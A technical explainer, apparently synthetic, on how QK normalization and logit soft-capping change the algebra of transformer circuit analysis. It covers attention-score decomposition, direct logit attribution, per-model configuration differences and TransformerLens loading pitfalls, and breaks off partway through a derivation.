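# QK Normalization and Logit Soft-Capping in Transformer Circuit Analysis

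## How attention scores and output logits are computed and bounded

Transformer language models predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Their attention heads compute scores that set how much each token position draws on the positions before it, and a final step produces one number per vocabulary entry, the output logits. Circuit analysis tries to explain a model's behaviour by tracing these scores and logits back to the weights and components that produce them. QK normalization and logit soft-capping change how a model computes them. QK normalization divides the vectors that a head compares by their size, while a soft cap smoothly compresses a score or logit to keep it below a fixed limit. Developers add them to keep training stable, but both changes also alter the algebra that circuit analysis relies on.

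### A standard attention head

Most circuit analysis still uses the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021). At each token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output back, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. MLP layers (small feed-forward networks) work on one position at a time. Attention layers move information between positions, and each consists of several heads that run in parallel and separately add their outputs to the residual stream.

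Take one head, and write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head has matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ that project $x$ down to a much smaller number of dimensions $d$, often 64 or 128. The position that receives information gets a query $q_i = W_Q^T x_i$. Every position it may read from gets a key $k_j = W_K^T x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V^T x_j$. Then

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad h_i = W_O^T \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

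The number $s_{ij}$ is the attention score (usually called the "attention logit" in engineering papers). The middle formula is the softmax, which turns a row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to average the values, and an output matrix $W_O$ maps the average back to the dimension of the residual stream.

Where a head attends and what it carries are separate matters in this picture. If an analyst records the attention weights on one input and holds them fixed, the rest of the head is linear, a trick that Elhage and colleagues use throughout. What remains to explain is the score, and substituting the definitions of query and key gives

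$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^T W_Q W_K^T x_j}{\sqrt d} = \frac{x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt d}.$$

Queries and keys have dropped out as separate objects. A single matrix $W_{QK}$, of rank at most $d$, summarises the head's QK circuit, and anyone with the weights can compute it without running the model. (Elhage and colleagues write it as $W_Q^T W_K$ because their matrices are transposed.)

### Why a score splits into pairs of features

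The expression $x_i^T W_{QK} x_j$ is bilinear: linear in $x_i$ while $x_j$ stays fixed, and linear in $x_j$ while $x_i$ stays fixed. Doubling the query-side vector doubles the score. If the two residual streams are sums, $x_i = \sum_a f_a$ and $x_j = \sum_b g_b$, the product multiplies out:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_a \sum_b f_a^T W_{QK}\, g_b .$$

Each term depends only on one query-side part and one key-side part. These parts can be the outputs of earlier heads or "features", which are directions in the residual stream that represent a recognisable property of the text.

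Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, built a method on this expansion and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts mentions an Aunt Mary Sue and ends with a second "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". In the heads responsible, a query-side "Mary" feature interacted with a key-side feature for the token after "Mary". Separately, features for the name of an aunt or uncle interacted with each other, and the cross terms between the two pairs were weak. To check that such terms matter causally, they used a similar prompt about an Aunt Sally and suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature on the key side, only inside the QK circuits of selected heads. The model stopped answering "Sally" and gave generic aunts' names instead.

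The bilinear form of the score needs two qualifications, even for a standard head. First, many models encode position by rotating queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, which inserts a rotation between $W_Q$ and $W_K^T$. The score is still bilinear for any given pair of positions, but the matrix changes with the distance between them. Second, nearly all models normalize the residual stream before each layer. Elhage and colleagues ignore this step because, up to a variable scaling, it can be folded into the adjacent weights; Kamath and colleagues linearize it. The standard bilinear score therefore already contains a frozen denominator, one number per position that analysts measure and then treat as a constant. All heads in a layer share that number, so it has little effect on comparisons between them.

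### What the softmax ignores

Adding a constant $b$ to every input of a softmax does not change its output, because the factor $e^b$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator and cancels. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (Henry, Dachapally et al., 2020) gives the example of the scores 760, 752 and 750, which produce the same weights as 12, 4 and 2, with about 0.9996 on the largest score and almost nothing on the others.

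For attention, this means that even a large term in the expansion above has no effect if it takes the same value at every key position. How much attention a position receives depends on its score relative to the scores at other positions. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a single score does not explain why one position outscores another, and that finding the important inhibitory terms still takes manual inspection. For outputs, it means that a component that raises all logits equally does not change the predicted probabilities. Analysts therefore usually explain the difference between two logits, such as those for a right and a wrong answer, where any shared shift cancels.

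### Direct logit attribution

The residual stream is a sum, and this makes output logits easy to split too. Let $x$ be the residual stream at the last layer and $o_c$ the vector that component $c$ (the embedding, a head, an MLP layer) added to it, so that $x = \sum_c o_c$. Before reading out the logits, the model normalizes $x$, typically by dividing it by its root mean square, $\rho = \mathrm{RMS}(x)$, and multiplying each coordinate by a learned gain $\gamma$. The logit of token $t$ is the dot product of the result with that token's unembedding vector $u_t$:

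$$z_t = \frac{u_t \cdot (\gamma \odot x)}{\rho} = \sum_c \frac{u_t \cdot (\gamma \odot o_c)}{\rho},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Each term on the right is the direct contribution of one component. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) presents the method as an extension of the logit lens, an older technique that reads a prediction off the residual stream at an intermediate layer, and goes on to split each head's contribution by the token it attended to.

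*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traced how language models learn invented labels from examples in a prompt. On each prompt, the contributions of all heads and MLP layers added up to within 0.05 nats of the model's own answer logit (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm). No single head directly contributed more than 0.2 nats, so an answer worth 1.3 nats needed direct contributions from at least seven heads.

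The formula's weakness is that it fixes $\rho$ at its value from the intact run, although $\rho$ depends on every component. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) calls this a fixed-scale approximation, and *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) also holds the denominator fixed. The sum divides the logit's actual value exactly, but it can mislead as a forecast of what would happen without a component. Suppose a component's output points exactly along $x$. Removing it shortens the residual stream, but the normalization restores the length, so the logit doesn't change. Direct logit attribution still gives that component a share. *READ* (2026), a paper on attribution in video models, measured the potential for this error. It found that 32–44% of the readout direction lay along the residual stream, where changes don't affect the logit. The median block also moved the residual stream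 by 23.8% of its length, so these changes are not infinitesimal. Any distortion from a soft cap adds to this error.

### QK normalization

QK normalization divides each query and each key by its own size before the dot product. In the root-mean-square form,

$$\hat q_i = \gamma_q \odot \frac{q_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(q_i)}, \qquad \hat k_j = \gamma_k \odot \frac{k_j}{\mathrm{RMS}(k_j)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(q) = \sqrt{\tfrac1d \sum_{m=1}^d q_m^2},$$

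and the score becomes $\hat q_i \cdot \hat k_j/\sqrt d$. The vectors $\gamma_q$ and $\gamma_k$ are the gains, fixed once training ends; *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026) writes the operation in this way. The norm denominators $\mathrm{RMS}(q_i)$ and $\mathrm{RMS}(k_j)$ are different on every input. Some versions have one scalar gain in place of a vector, as in *IMU-1* (2026).

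The division puts every query on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, as Zhang and Sennrich (2019) pointed out when they introduced this normalization in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. With all gains equal to one, the score is therefore $\sqrt d$ times the cosine of the angle between query and key. It cannot exceed $\sqrt d$, or about 11.3 for a head with 128 dimensions. With gains, the limit is $\sqrt d$ times the largest absolute product $\gamma_{q,m}\gamma_{k,m}$ over the coordinates $m$. The gains are learned, so this limit can move during training. In the runs that *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) reports, the maximum score rose slowly and then levelled off. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) describes a model for tabular data in which the gains kept growing and compounded with another learned scale, until the developers removed both.

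The above assumes headwise normalization, in which each head's query has its own denominator. Layerwise normalization treats the queries of all $H$ heads as one long vector with a single denominator. One head can then account for most of that vector's length, and if the same is true of its keys, the limit on its scores is $H$ times higher. For 32 heads of 128 dimensions with unit gains, the limit is 362 instead of 11.3. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) found a similar effect in practice. Combining layerwise normalization with the Muon optimizer led to persistent score growth, concentrated in a few outlier heads, and headwise normalization suppressed it.

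QK normalization divides out the lengths of queries and keys, which carry information in a standard head. A query's length multiplies all the scores in its row, so it sets how sharply that position attends. A key's length sets how strongly its token attracts queries in general. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) argues against the technique on these grounds and proposes a bounded alternative that stays sensitive to query and key lengths.

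### The soft cap

A soft cap replaces a raw value $x$ with $c\tanh(x/c)$, where $\tanh$ is an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1. The result always lies between $-c$ and $c$. Google's report on its Gemma 2 models, *Gemma 2* (2024), gives this formula with $c = 50$ for attention scores and $c = 30$ for output logits. How much the cap distorts depends only on depth into the cap, the absolute raw value divided by $c$:

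| Depth into the cap | Raw score, c = 50 | Capped score | Slope of the cap there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 5 | 4.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 23.1 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 50 | 38.1 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 100 | 48.2 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 150 | 49.8 | 0.01 |

The slope is the fraction of a small change in the raw value that reaches the capped value. Nearly all of the change reaches it at depth 0.1, but only about one hundredth does at depth 3.

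A soft cap preserves the order of the logits but not the differences between them. Adding a constant to every softmax input leaves the weights unchanged, but adding one to every raw score before the cap can change them. Henry and colleagues' example uses the scores 12, 4 and 2, and the same scores with 748 added to each. With a cap of 50, the first set comes out nearly unchanged and still puts more than 99.9% of the weight on the first position. The shifted scores, 760, 752 and 750, all come out as 50 to many decimal places, so each position gets a third of the weight.

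### The instability behind both

These changes address a problem that begins with the lengths of queries and keys. Anson and Aitchison (2025), in *Controlling changes to attention logits*, note that query and key weights tend to grow large if unconstrained. To first order, a small training step changes a score by roughly $(q \cdot \Delta k + \Delta q \cdot k)/\sqrt d$, so long queries magnify changes to the keys and long keys magnify changes to the queries. *QUEST* (2026) describes an additional feedback in which a token's key and the queries that read from it lengthen together when the token's information helps reduce the loss. As scores spread out, the softmax puts nearly all its weight on one position. Its derivative is then close to zero, which leaves little gradient to correct the head.

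The best-known case is a vision model described in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani et al., 2023). The training loss fell normally at first, then climbed within 2,000 steps. In an 8-billion-parameter version, attention scores exceeded 50,000 in magnitude and attention collapsed onto single positions. Normalizing queries and keys, an idea the paper credits to unpublished work by Justin Gilmer and others, prevented the divergence.

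In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced the failure in small models by raising the learning rate. With QK normalization, they could train a model of 1.2 billion parameters at a learning rate of 0.3. They found that the large scores came from longer queries and keys, not from better alignment between them. They hypothesize that this happens because scores depend quadratically on the size of the parameters, so doubling both $W_Q$ and $W_K$ quadruples every score.

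Rybakov, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Methods of Improving LLM Training Stability*, compared QK normalization and soft-capping in a language model with 830 million parameters. The unmodified model trained at a learning rate of 0.006 and diverged at 0.008. With either QK normalization or a soft cap of 50 on attention scores, it trained at 0.04 and diverged at 0.06. With both, it also trained at 0.06. At an ordinary learning rate, only QK normalization improved the model's predictions. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 10.84, compared with 11.19 for the baseline and 11.24 for the soft cap, with a margin of error of 0.1. They ran each setting with only one random seed, so the exact thresholds are not reliable, but the gap between 0.008 and 0.04 is large. Both methods prevent runaway growth in attention scores but still allow sharp attention. If one position scores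 50 and another scores 40, the second receives less than one part in 20,000 of the attention.

Wortsman and colleagues observed a separate instability in output logits, which drifted to very negative values late in training in models without weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero). The prediction loss doesn't prevent this drift, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the loss unchanged. They countered it with z-loss, an extra penalty on the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) treats the final soft cap as another way to deal with growing logits.

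The choice of remedy matters more to an analyst than how well it works, because QK normalization and soft caps remain in the finished model, while z-loss and QK clip act only during training. Anson and Aitchison describe QK clip as scaling down the query and key weights whenever scores pass a threshold. A finished model that relied only on z-loss or QK clip computes its scores and logits in the standard way, so the formulas above apply to it unchanged.

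### Where the two techniques came from

Both techniques were first used for purposes other than preventing divergence in large models. In *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, Bello, Pham and colleagues (2016) trained a network to find short tours through a set of cities and computed its choice probabilities as $\mathrm{softmax}(C\tanh(u))$ with $C = 10$. They wanted the network to keep exploring alternatives, and reported marginal gains. Their function multiplies small values by 10, whereas today's soft cap, $c\tanh(x/c)$, leaves them almost unchanged. Gemma 2's report cites their paper for its own soft cap. Gemma 3 replaced soft-capping with QK normalization, as described in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025).

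Henry and colleagues introduced query-key normalization for translation between languages with little training data. They divided each head's queries and keys by their Euclidean length and multiplied the resulting cosine by one learned number. They hoped this would keep the softmax from saturating and so allow more diffuse attention. Translation scores rose by an average of 0.928 BLEU points over five language pairs. For the 22-billion-parameter vision transformer, Djolonga and colleagues instead used layer normalization without its usual mean subtraction, which amounts to the root-mean-square form now common in language models.

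### The two assumptions at stake

Circuit analysis assumes that an attention score is bilinear in the residual streams at its two positions. QK normalization breaks this assumption because it divides the query and key by quantities that depend on those streams. Suppose a query in two dimensions is the sum of (3, 0) and (0, 4), and the key points along the first axis. In a standard head, removing (0, 4) doesn't change the score. With QK normalization and unit gains, removing it raises the score from 0.85 to 1.41, because the shorter query is divided by a smaller number. A soft cap on attention scores also breaks bilinearity, because it applies a nonlinear function to the score after the dot product is computed.

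The other assumption is that an output logit, with the final denominator frozen, is a sum of contributions from components. QK normalization preserves this sum because it affects where heads attend, not how their outputs add up. Qwen3-4B, one of the models in Gao and Gao's study, uses QK normalization. A soft cap on the output logits makes the contributions no longer additive. If two components each contribute 20 to a raw logit and the cap is 30, each alone would give a capped logit of 17.5, but together they give 26.1 instead of 35.

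## Identifying the modifications in a model and loading it correctly

Before choosing a decomposition, an analyst has to find out which of these modifications a model has and make sure the analysis software applies them. Both steps are easy to get wrong because libraries use different names for the same setting, technical reports leave settings out, and a model can still write fluent text without its attention cap.

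### Configuration, weights and code

Checkpoints on Hugging Face, the main public host for open models, come with a configuration file. Gemma 2's file sets the caps with `attn_logit_softcapping` and `final_logit_softcapping`, which Hugging Face's *Gemma2* documentation lists with defaults of 50 and 30. Google's own library calls the final cap `final_logit_softcap`. TransformerLens, an open-source library for recording and editing a model's internal activations, calls the two caps `attn_scores_soft_cap` and `output_logits_soft_cap`, where zero means no cap.

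QK normalization often has no entry in the configuration, because the model's code always applies it. The weight names are a better guide, since a norm with learned gains usually has tensors called something like `q_norm.weight` and `k_norm.weight`. A norm without gains, as in Meta's code for Llama 4, has no tensors and appears only in the forward pass.

Gemma 4 shows why the checkpoint's own configuration matters. The architecture section of the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) mentions QK normalization but no soft cap. Hugging Face's *Gemma4 Unified* (2026), which documents the 12B version, lists the final logit cap as a setting that defaults to none. Yet configuration files published with Gemma 4 checkpoints, including the one for E4B, set it to 30, and Meta's fairseq2 library lists logit soft-capping among the family's features. Someone who trusted the report or the class default would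 treat a capped logit as a plain sum. Searching the code for "softcap" can cause the opposite error, because Gemma 4 has an attention cap, but only in its audio encoder.

A model's class or family name doesn't reliably indicate which modifications it has, either. At least one published checkpoint built on the Gemma 3 class has a final logit cap of 30, although Google's Gemma 3 has none. Marin 32B's developers added QK normalization partway through pretraining to stop loss spikes, so anyone comparing checkpoints from that run has to check each one for it.

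### The main model families

| Model | Queries and keys | Attention cap | Final cap | Form of the stored gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 | Not normalized | 50 | 30 | No QK gain |
| Gemma 3 | Normalized headwise | None | None | 1 + g |
| Gemma 4 (text decoder) | Normalized headwise | None | 30 in published configurations | g |
| OLMo 2 and 3 | Normalized layerwise | None | None | g |
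| Qwen3 | Normalized headwise | None | None | g |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Only the latent vectors behind them | None | None | g |
| Kimi K2 | QK-Clip during training | None | None | No QK gain |

The final logit cap differs between Gemma generations. Google's documentation for its Gemma library lists no final cap for the 4B version of Gemma 3, but Gemma 4 has one again. An analysis of Gemma 4 therefore has to account for both QK normalization and capped output logits.

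DeepSeek-V3 uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), which saves memory by storing one short latent vector per token and reconstructing keys and values from it. The model normalizes this vector, and a similar one for queries, *before* applying the matrices that produce each head's queries and keys. This doesn't fix the lengths of the queries and keys themselves, so scores have no built-in limit. The latent norms divide by values that depend on the input, but all heads in a layer share these values, as they do with an ordinary norm before the layer.

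According to the Gemma 4 technical report, the global attention layers of all but the two smallest models reuse keys as values, so editing $W_K$ in such a layer changes what a head carries as well as where it attends. In the two smallest models, 20 of E2B's 35 layers and 18 of E4B's 42 layers share keys and values with other layers. A query matrix from one of these layers has to be paired with the key matrix from the layer that produced the keys, and with the residual stream at that layer. Gemma 4 also normalizes values, so even with fixed attention weights, a head is linear only after freezing one more denominator per key position.

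### Headwise or layerwise

The shape of the gain usually shows whether normalization is headwise or layerwise. For a layer with 32 query heads of 128 dimensions, a `q_norm` weight of length 128 suggests headwise normalization and one of length 4,096 suggests layerwise. The OLMo 3 loading code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/pretrained/weight_conversions/olmo3.py* (2026) describes the model's norms as acting on the full projected vectors. In some OLMo models, several query heads share each key head, so the key gain is shorter than the query gain.

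Common headwise implementations of QK normalization give each head its own denominator but share one gain vector across all heads, as described in *QK-Normed MLA*. In a layerwise implementation, all heads share one denominator, and each head has its own segment of a longer gain vector. Applying the first 128 entries of an OLMo gain vector to every head therefore gives wrong results for every head except the first. The shared denominator also lets one head's activity change another head's scores.

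### Before or after the rotation

Most of the models in the table normalize queries and keys before applying rotary position encoding, the rotation by position-dependent angles described earlier. The order has no effect on the denominators, because a rotation preserves length. It does matter for the gains. Write $R_i$ for the rotation at position $i$ and leave out the denominators and the usual scaling. Normalizing first gives

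$$s_{ij} \propto (\gamma_q \odot q_i)^T R_i^T R_j\,(\gamma_k \odot k_j),$$

and $R_i^T R_j$ depends only on the distance between the positions. The gains can be multiplied into $W_Q$ and $W_K$ once and forgotten. Rotating first gives

$$s_{ij} \propto q_i^T R_i^T\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma_q \odot \gamma_k)\,R_j\, k_j,$$

where the gains sit between the two rotations and cannot move into the weights. The score can now depend on absolute position. Take one rotated pair of coordinates with gain products 4 and 1, and let query and key both be (1, 0). At an angle of zero the pair contributes 4. If both positions rotate by 90 degrees, the distance between them is still zero but the pair contributes 1. This complication disappears if the two coordinates of every pair have the same gain product, and also if there are no gains.

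### g or 1 + g, and the scale of the score

Some code multiplies by the stored gain $g$, and some multiplies by $1+g$, in which case a stored value of zero has no effect. In *Contributing Gemma 4 support and ONNX export optimizations*, a Hugging Face forum post, a developer points out that Gemma 2 uses $1+g$ and Gemma 4 uses $g$. huseyincavusbi makes the same distinction between Gemma 1–3 and Gemma 4 in *Feat/gemma4 adapters*, a proposed addition to TransformerLens from June 2026. The convention also changes within the Qwen family, where Qwen3 uses $g$ but the later Qwen3-Next uses the zero-centred form, $1+g$.

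The resulting errors are large because the query gain and the key gain multiply. If Gemma 3 stores 0.2 for a coordinate in both the query and the key, the product of the gains is 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. Reading the stored values as the gains gives 0.04, which is 36 times too small. The opposite mistake, adding one to a Gemma 4 gain of 1 in both the query and the key, makes that coordinate's contribution four times too large. A conversion script may already have added the one, and comparing the loaded tensor with the one in the checkpoint can show whether it did.

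The division by $\sqrt d$ also needs checking, because models scale their scores differently. Gemma 2 takes its scale from a separate setting, `query_pre_attn_scalar`, which need not equal the head dimension. Gemma 4 doesn't divide at all, so its learned gains have to set the scale. With unit gains, scores in a local head of 256 dimensions could reach 256, whereas dividing by $\sqrt d$ would limit them to 16. Code that wrongly includes this division makes every score in such a head 16 times too small.

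### Stabilisers that need no correction

Other methods control attention scores during training and leave an ordinary head behind. QK-Clip, which Moonshot AI used for Kimi K2, is the best known. Anson and Aitchison give its rule. After each training step, take the largest score $S_{\max}$ that a head has produced since the last step and a threshold $\tau$, and compute

$$\lambda = \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{S_{\max}}\right), \qquad W_Q \leftarrow \sqrt{\lambda}\,W_Q, \qquad W_K \leftarrow \sqrt{\lambda}\,W_K .$$

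With a threshold of 100 and a largest score of 400, $\lambda$ is 0.25, so the rule halves both matrices and reduces all of the head's scores to a quarter of their original values. In MLA, the heads share the rotary part of the key, so scaling it for one head would affect the others. The rule therefore leaves that part alone and scales the matching part of the query by the full $\lambda$. Anson and Aitchison tested thresholds of 30 and 100, the values from the original work on Kimi K2.

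In a finished model trained with QK-Clip, a score can still exceed the threshold on a new input. The name makes QK-Clip easy to confuse with a soft cap, and *QK-Normed MLA* in places describes it as clipping the scores. The analyst should still check for latent norms like those in DeepSeek-V3, which are separate from QK-Clip.

Anson and Aitchison's own method, QuacK, leaves even less trace in the trained model. It sets the learning rate of $W_Q$ in inverse proportion to the size of $W_K$, and vice versa, so that long keys no longer magnify the effect of an update to the query weights. In their runs with models of about one billion parameters, QuacK with standard attention performed slightly worse than QK normalization, while QuacK with MLA performed better than QK-Clip. Another technique they cite, σReparam, rescales the weight matrices by their largest singular value. This scaling is constant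 once training ends, so it can be merged into the matrices and the score remains bilinear.

QK-Normed MLA looks similar on a list of stabilisers but does change the finished head. It splits each query and key into a content part and a rotary part and normalizes the two separately. Up to the usual scaling, and with the rotations inside $q^r$ and $k^r$, the score is

$$s_{ij} \propto \frac{(\gamma_q^c \odot q_i^c)\cdot(\gamma_k^c \odot k_j^c)}{\mathrm{RMS}(q_i^c)\,\mathrm{RMS}(k_j^c)} + \frac{(\gamma_q^r \odot q_i^r)\cdot(\gamma_k^r \odot k_j^r)}{\mathrm{RMS}(q_i^r)\,\mathrm{RMS}(k_j^r)} .$$

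Each pair of positions thus involves four denominators, and a change in the content part doesn't affect the rotary term's denominators. This can be hard to see in the fast version of the code, which multiplies the content gains into a projection matrix in advance and stores the inverse of the key's size for each token and key head. Someone skimming that code may find an extra multiplication just before the softmax but no key norm. In models with 400 million parameters, the method raised average benchmark accuracy from 44.75 with QK-Clip to 46.33, so it may well be used in larger models.

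### Attention kernels that leave out the cap

Even with the right configuration, the software that computes attention may ignore the cap. For speed, most libraries use fused kernels, which compute the scores, the softmax and the weighted average in one pass and never store the full table of scores. The cap must be applied to the scores before the softmax, so the kernel itself must support it. PyTorch's standard function, `scaled_dot_product_attention`, has no argument for a soft cap. If a library passes Gemma 2's queries and keys to this function, the model runs with uncapped attention and raises no error.

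The example for the 27B model in Hugging Face's Gemma 2 documentation uses this type of attention (`attn_implementation="sdpa"`) and doesn't mention what happens to the cap. Whether a given version applies the cap needs testing. The slower "eager" implementation computes the scores explicitly, so it is the safe choice for analysis once its code has been checked for the $\tanh$.

The effect of omitting the cap depends on how large the raw scores are relative to it. Raw scores of 5 and 4 give almost the same weights with or without a cap of 50. Raw scores of 100 and 90 become 48.2 and 47.3 with the cap, which splits attention between the two positions about 70 to 30. Without the cap, the higher-scoring position gets more than 99.99%. A kernel that omits the cap can therefore leave most heads looking normal while making a few look far more selective than they are in the trained model.

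### What TransformerLens changes on loading

By default, TransformerLens rewrites a model's weights to make them easier to interpret. One step, weight folding, multiplies a norm's gain into the weight matrix applied to the norm's output. This is exact when the norm comes just before the matrix. OLMo 2 instead normalizes the *output* of each attention and MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream. The May 2026 loading code, shown in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), therefore turns folding off for OLMo 2 and prints a warning.

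The loading function checks only for OLMo 2. OLMo 3 has the same layout, and its conversion code stores the gain applied after attention under `ln1.w`, the name other models use for the norm before attention. Folding this gain into $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ would wrongly apply it before attention. `from_pretrained_no_processing` turns off all the rewriting steps, so it is the better choice for OLMo 3 unless a test shows that a given version handles this correctly.

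For OLMo 2, the loader also turns off the centring of weights that write to the residual stream, a step that accompanies folding. Centring relies on a norm that subtracts the mean, which the root-mean-square norms in all these models do not do, so it should be off for the others as well. The library does not centre the unembedding weights of any model with a final cap, because adding a constant to every logit before the cap changes the output probabilities.

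These safeguards may not be fully tested. The test-coverage reports that reproduce the library's code show that the recorded test run never entered the branches for QK normalization, the attention cap, the final cap or the OLMo 2 check. The code looks correct, and other tests may cover these branches, but users can't assume that anyone has compared the library's results with those of the original models.

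### What the hooks record

TransformerLens records activations at named points called hooks. In TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/abstract_attention.py* (2026), the order of operations shows what each of them holds:

| Name | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| `hook_q`, `hook_k` | Queries and keys before QK normalization and rotation |
| `hook_rot_q`, `hook_rot_k` | Queries and keys after QK normalization and rotation |
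| `hook_attn_scores` | Scores after scaling, cap and mask |
| `hook_pattern` | Attention weights |
| `attn.QK` | $W_Q W_K^T$ from the weights, without gains, denominators or rotation |
| Returned logits | Output logits after the final cap |

The same intervention on a head's query can have different effects at `hook_q` and `hook_rot_q`. Under headwise normalization, doubling the query at `hook_q` has essentially no effect because the norm divides the factor out, but doubling it at `hook_rot_q` doubles the head's raw scores. An experimenter who tries only `hook_q` could wrongly conclude that the query has no influence.

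No hook holds the raw attention score, but it can be computed reliably as the dot product of `hook_rot_q` and `hook_rot_k`, with each query head matched to the right key head, divided by `attn_scale`. Inverting the cap with $c\,\mathrm{artanh}(s/c)$, where $s$ is the capped score and $c$ is the cap, works near zero but loses precision as $s$ approaches $\pm c$. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, values between 32 and 64 are 0.25 apart, so for a raw score of 100 under a cap of 50, rounding alone can shift the recovered value by almost 2. Raw output logits pose a similar problem, which can be solved by reading the unembedding output before the final cap.

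A model can normalize queries and keys even when the library's `use_qk_norm` flag is off. The flag switches on only headwise normalization. OLMo models also normalize queries and keys, but the library handles them in a separate branch that depends on the architecture's name, so their flag stays off. Checking whether `attn.q_norm` exists detects the normalization in these models too.

### Reproducing the original logits

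The most useful test is to run the same tokens through the analysis version and the original implementation and compare the logits. The original should run with eager attention, and both should use 32-bit precision to keep rounding errors small. The input should be token IDs rather than text, because TransformerLens adds a start-of-text token by default and the other library may not. Some prompts should be longer than the local attention window (4,096 tokens in Gemma 2), since errors in rotary embeddings or masking may not show up on shorter ones.

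Capped logits can match closely even when the raw logits differ, so a comparison between two versions of a model should cover both. With a cap of 30 and a raw logit of 60, for example, an error of 1 in the raw logit changes the capped value by only 0.07. In an uncapped model, centring the unembedding weights shifts all the logits at a given position by the same constant, so the comparison should use log probabilities instead. If the two versions disagree, comparing the residual stream layer by layer shows where they first diverge.

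Two implementations can also agree because both leave out the same step. To rule this out, an analyst can compute a few attention scores by hand from `hook_q` and `hook_k`, applying the norm, gain, rotation, scale and cap in turn, and compare them with `hook_attn_scores`. Switching off each modification should change the result. If removing the attention cap changes nothing, either the scores on those prompts are all small or the cap was never active, and the analyst can tell which from the raw scores. QK-Normed MLA ran a check of this kind before training, comparing the scores from its fast code with an explicit calculation on random inputs.

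The proposal to add Gemma 4 to TransformerLens includes tests that compare logits with Hugging Face's version, but huseyincavusbi verified the 26B and 31B models with that comparison switched off. A reviewer noticed in the logs that output was stuck in loops such as "expensive and expensive" and asked for a run of the original 31B model to compare. If the original produced coherent text, that would suggest a bug in the new code, possibly in the rotation, the soft cap or the attention. If it also looped, the more likely cause would be the text generation settings.

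## Reading an attention head's weights when queries and keys are normalized

In a standard head, the matrix $W_{QK}$ determines the attention score for any pair of inputs, so an analyst can learn a good deal before running the model. With QK normalization, the score still has a bilinear part that comes directly from the weights, but the model divides it by two numbers that depend on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ separately.

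### The exact score

Start with headwise normalization and no rotary encoding. Substituting $q_i = W_Q^T x_i$ and $k_j = W_K^T x_j$ into the normalized score gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\frac{x_i^T\, W_Q\,\Gamma\, W_K^T\, x_j}{\mathrm{RMS}(q_i)\;\mathrm{RMS}(k_j)}, \qquad \Gamma = \mathrm{diag}(\gamma_q \odot \gamma_k).$$

The numerator is bilinear, and its matrix $C = W_Q \Gamma W_K^T$ can be called the core. Each denominator is the root of a quadratic form in the residual stream at one position:

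$$\mathrm{RMS}(q_i) = \sqrt{\tfrac1d\, x_i^T W_Q W_Q^T x_i}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(k_j) = \sqrt{\tfrac1d\, x_j^T W_K W_K^T x_j}.$$

The gains appear only in the core because the model applies them after normalizing the queries and keys. Code that multiplies the gains into $W_Q$ and $W_K$ must therefore keep the original matrices to compute the denominators. Implementations also add a tiny constant inside each square root, which matters only for queries and keys with very small norms.

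The fast code in *QK-Normed MLA* relies on this factorisation. It stores the inverse key sizes, which take up 1.56% as much space as the latent vectors when each latent vector has 512 numbers and there are eight key heads. An analyst who has the core is likewise missing only one number for each query and one for each key. The query's denominator affects only how sharply the head attends, whereas the keys' denominators can change which position gets the most attention.

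In most models, the norm before the attention layer has already divided $x_i$ by a denominator that standard analysis has to treat as constant. Normalizing queries and keys also removes this complication from the attention score, because the denominator scales $q_i$ and $\mathrm{RMS}(q_i)$ equally and cancels. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* proves that the score doesn't change under any positive rescaling of a token's vector. When the tiny constant in the RMS denominator is included, the score's remaining sensitivity to rescaling falls off with the cube of the vector's length. The head's values still depend on the earlier norm's denominator.

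### Rotary encoding keeps the two gains apart

When a model rotates queries and keys after normalizing them, as most do, the core depends on the distance $\Delta$ between the positions:

$$C(\Delta) = W_Q\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma_q)\,R_\Delta\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma_k)\,W_K^T .$$

The rotation $R_\Delta$ acts on pairs of coordinates. For one pair with query gains $a_1, a_2$, key gains $b_1, b_2$ and rotation angle $\theta$, the part between the weight matrices is

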